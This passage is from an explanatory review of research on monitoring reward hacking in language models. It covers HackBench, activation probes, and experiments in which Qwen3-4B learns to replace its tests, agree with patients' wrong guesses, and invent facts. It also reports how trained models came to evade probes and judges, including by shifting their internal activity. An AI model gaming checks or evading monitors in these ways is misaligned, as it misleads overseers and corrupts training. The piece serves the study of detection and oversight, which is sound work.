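The average rose from 85.9% to 89.5%, but most of the gain came from a single source, and the result for School of Reward Hacks got much worse. Training also made the model far too confident in some of its wrong answers. A follow-up that used reinforcement learning to reward accurate probabilities avoided the drop on School of Reward Hacks, but its small improvement was not statistically significant.

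When all six sources contributed to the training data, the detector's AUROC on new examples was 99.7%. A developer who saw only this figure would have greatly overestimated the detector's performance on an unfamiliar source. Quan and colleagues warn that a detector can learn a source's templates, formatting and labelling method, much as a robot failure detector can learn the rule used to inject failures.

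Changing the format did even more damage. A model trained on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking scored 99.9% on new questions but 49.2% on ordinary transcripts, no better than guessing. It had scored 78.3% on those transcripts before the training.

### Hacks injected into honest research

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, which tests whether a monitor can find the exact commands that make up a hack. The benchmark's transcripts come from agents working on 13 machine learning tasks, such as training a language model within a fixed budget. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

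Li and colleagues first looked for natural hacks, but agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types. The benchmark therefore contains 41 transcripts with natural hacks and 128 with injected ones. GLM-5.2, a language model, injected each hack by adding commands to an honest transcript and changing any later output that those commands would have affected. Two other models checked the result, and people settled the models' disagreements.

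The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70% precision, 73% recall and 65% F1. Most of the eight monitors had an F1 below 53%. GLM-5.2, which had written the injected hacks, came last with 32%. F1 is strict here because a monitor that finds the only hacked command but also flags one honest command scores 67%.

Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for natural and injected hacks, and readers can infer little about the difference from the overall score. Claude Opus 5 would have the same average whether it scored 100% on natural hacks and 54% on injected ones, or 0% on natural hacks and 86% on injected ones.

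Even separate scores for natural and injected hacks would need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for natural hacks before people checked them, so the benchmark leaves out any that it missed. Injected hacks have a different bias, because the agent's later commands stay the same and it goes on behaving like an agent that never cheated. This could make the hack stand out or remove clues that a real cheater would leave. Every transcript in the benchmark contains a hack, so the test doesn't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

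### Probes trained on text the model did not write

A model has internal activity when it reads as well as when it writes, so a probe can learn from text by any author. A developer can record the model's activity as it reads other models' hacks and train the probe on the recordings. This provides plenty of examples, but the model's activity may be different when it produces its own hacks.

Some results with artificial text are encouraging. Probes trained on synthetic data to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm had an average AUROC above 91% on varied real-world data, according to an abstract that the ICML conference site lists under the title *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. But a probe can recognize such conversations largely from their subject, whereas a hack and an honest solution can address the same problem in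 similar code.

In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested spam and dishonesty probes trained on very few genuine examples. Adding examples written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of genuine ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained probes for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in three environments where it learns to hack its reward without being prompted to. In the coding environment, it can replace the tests for its program with tests it wrote. In medical chat, it gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third environment, it writes short biographies and gets extra credit for detail, so it learns to invent facts.

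One set of probes was trained on existing datasets about deception, flattery and invented facts. The other was trained on responses by the original model and by models that had already learned to hack in the same environment. The table gives each set's AUROC on responses from that environment.

| Environment | Probe trained on unrelated data | Probe trained on the environment's own hacks |
|---|---|---|
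| Coding | 84% | 98% |
| Medical chat | 65% | 91% |
| Biographies | 68% | 92% |

The unrelated data differed in subject as well as authorship, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap. The two columns also come from test sets of different sizes, and the second biography figure is based on only 93 responses. Still, general examples of dishonesty were clearly a poor substitute for the hacks that training produced.

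### When the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward

The monitors described so far only observe the model, so training does not reward it for fooling them. They can still become less accurate if the model changes for other reasons, as the fixed monitor for simulated cars did. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a probe after training has ended, so the model is not rewarded for fooling it either. The probe compares the model's activity with the average difference in activity between hacking and honest responses. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system adjusts the activity to make hacking less likely. The paper reports that such probes detect hacking easily, but leaves the study of models trained to evade them to future work.

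A monitor can also be used in training, as Robometer was with the simulated robot, and training then favours whatever the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B.

In the coding environment, a program earned 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten training runs. Wong and colleagues then subtracted 3.0 points whenever a monitor flagged a response. The monitor was either the probe trained on unrelated data, which was 76% accurate before training, or a judge that was 86% accurate. Most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

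The model evaded the probe in two ways. First, its hacks shifted toward ones that the probe would have missed from the start. Later, once hacking was common, its internal activity also changed so that the same text received a lower score. The model had no access to the probe, so the penalties alone were enough to cause this. Probes on most of the other layers that Wong and colleagues checked did not show the same drop in scores.

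Evasion of one judge also carried over to others. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges not used in training. A second monitor kept out of training is therefore not a fully independent check if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

### Random errors and systematic errors

To separate a monitor's accuracy from its weaknesses, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors. They randomly reversed some of the correct labels for responses, so that the monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 70% and 90% monitors suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

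The rewards explain why a 90% monitor can work. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, and the monitor catches it 90% of the time, so the average reward is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8.

When hacking started to spread, the model solved about 35% of the problems that it attempted honestly. If the monitor also wrongly penalizes 10% of honest attempts, and all of them are valid code, their average reward is

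0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

Trying to solve the problem therefore earns more reward on average than hacking. A monitor with random errors is equally likely to miss any kind of hack. An occasional hack gets through and earns the full 3.5 points, but copying it doesn't make the next one more likely to get through.

Suppose another monitor also catches 90% of hacks but always misses one kind, which makes up the remaining 10%. The average reward for hacking is still 0.8 at first, but the missed kind earns 3.5 points every time, while the others earn 0.5. The training method compares 16 responses to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average, so the missed kind becomes more common. If it replaces all the others, the monitor's recall falls from 90% to zero without any change to the monitor.

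The two monitors would score equally well on a test using hacks collected before training. The test measures how many errors a monitor makes, but the result of training also depends on whether those errors follow a pattern.

Random errors don't make a weak monitor sufficient, however. If the monitor is right a fraction a of the time and the model solves a fraction s of the problems, honest attempts pay better only when

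a > 1 − s/2.

With s at 35%, the monitor has to be more than 82.5% accurate. Against the 70% monitor, hacking earns an average of 1.4 points, while honest attempts earn only 0.65. The model therefore still had an incentive to hack, so this monitor did better than the real ones mainly because they did so badly once the model had learned in training to exploit their errors.

Random errors are also an idealization. Wong and colleagues could produce them only because they already knew which responses were hacks. A real monitor's errors depend on its input, so they usually follow a pattern.

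### Probes trained on earlier runs' hacks

The best real examples for a monitor might be hacks from earlier training runs in the same environment. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three runs without a monitor, then used it to penalize hacking in ten new runs. Three of these repeated the original runs with the same random seeds, which mainly set the order of the training problems. The other seven used new seeds.

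The probe suppressed hacking with both the original and the new seeds, and none of the three repeated runs ended in hacking. With the original seeds, the probe's score for the same text, which runs from 0 to 1, didn't change on average. But with the new seeds, the model's internal activity changed so that the score fell by an average of 0.32. That drop was similar to the 0.24 drop for the probe trained on unrelated data, which had failed to prevent hacking.

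Hacks from the same model, environment and loophole were therefore enough to suppress the behaviour, but not to stop the model's activity from shifting away from what the probe detects. This shift may not always hide hacks. In a separate run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, but its activity still shifted until the probe stopped raising false alarms. The difference between old and new seeds is also uncertain because there were only three repeated runs.

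To use this approach in practice, a developer would have to let each run learn to hack, train a probe on the results, and then repeat the run with the same seed. Wong and colleagues think this would probably take too much computation for most large-scale training.

### Designs that worked better

A more capable judge can be harder to exploit even if it is no more accurate at the start. GLM 5.1 and the original judge, Qwen3 235B, were both about 85% to 86% accurate before training. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

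Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop hacking, because hacking still increased the model's reward even when the monitor caught it. Large penalties suppressed hacking more often, but the model then learned mainly from the monitor's output. With the largest penalty, which scaled with the probe's score for how suspicious each response was, 40% of runs broke down and the model produced only wrong answers.

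An alternative is to leave flagged responses out of training without penalizing them. With probes, this prevented the change in internal activity, because the model no longer increased its reward by lowering the probe's score. It did not stop the model from learning hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to leave every hack out of the training data, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They had counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and also failed to solve the problem. Correct solutions that replaced the tests therefore stayed in the data, and the model still learned to replace tests. They recommend combining this method with a sensitive monitor that also removes these borderline cases.

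Easier problems reduced hacking with no change to the monitor. On the hardest set of problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On the easiest set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and hacking began an average of 70 steps later. This is consistent with the reward calculation, in which the accuracy required of a monitor with random errors falls from 90% at a solution rate of 20% to about 75% at a rate of 49%.

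Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two environments. In medical chat, the original probe had not reduced hacking. When they used easier problems, lowered the threshold and left flagged responses out of training, the probe cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. An improved judge did about as well.

At its new threshold, the medical probe caught 75% of hacks in a test but also flagged 48% of honest responses. So many false alarms would make a monitor almost useless if it were used only to raise alerts, because someone has to investigate them. When a monitor is used only to select training data, a false alarm just removes one response out of many.

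In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points. With this judge, 32% of facts were correct, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% when the reward had no loophole. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the examples in an earlier test, but it caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged as the model learned to invent facts.
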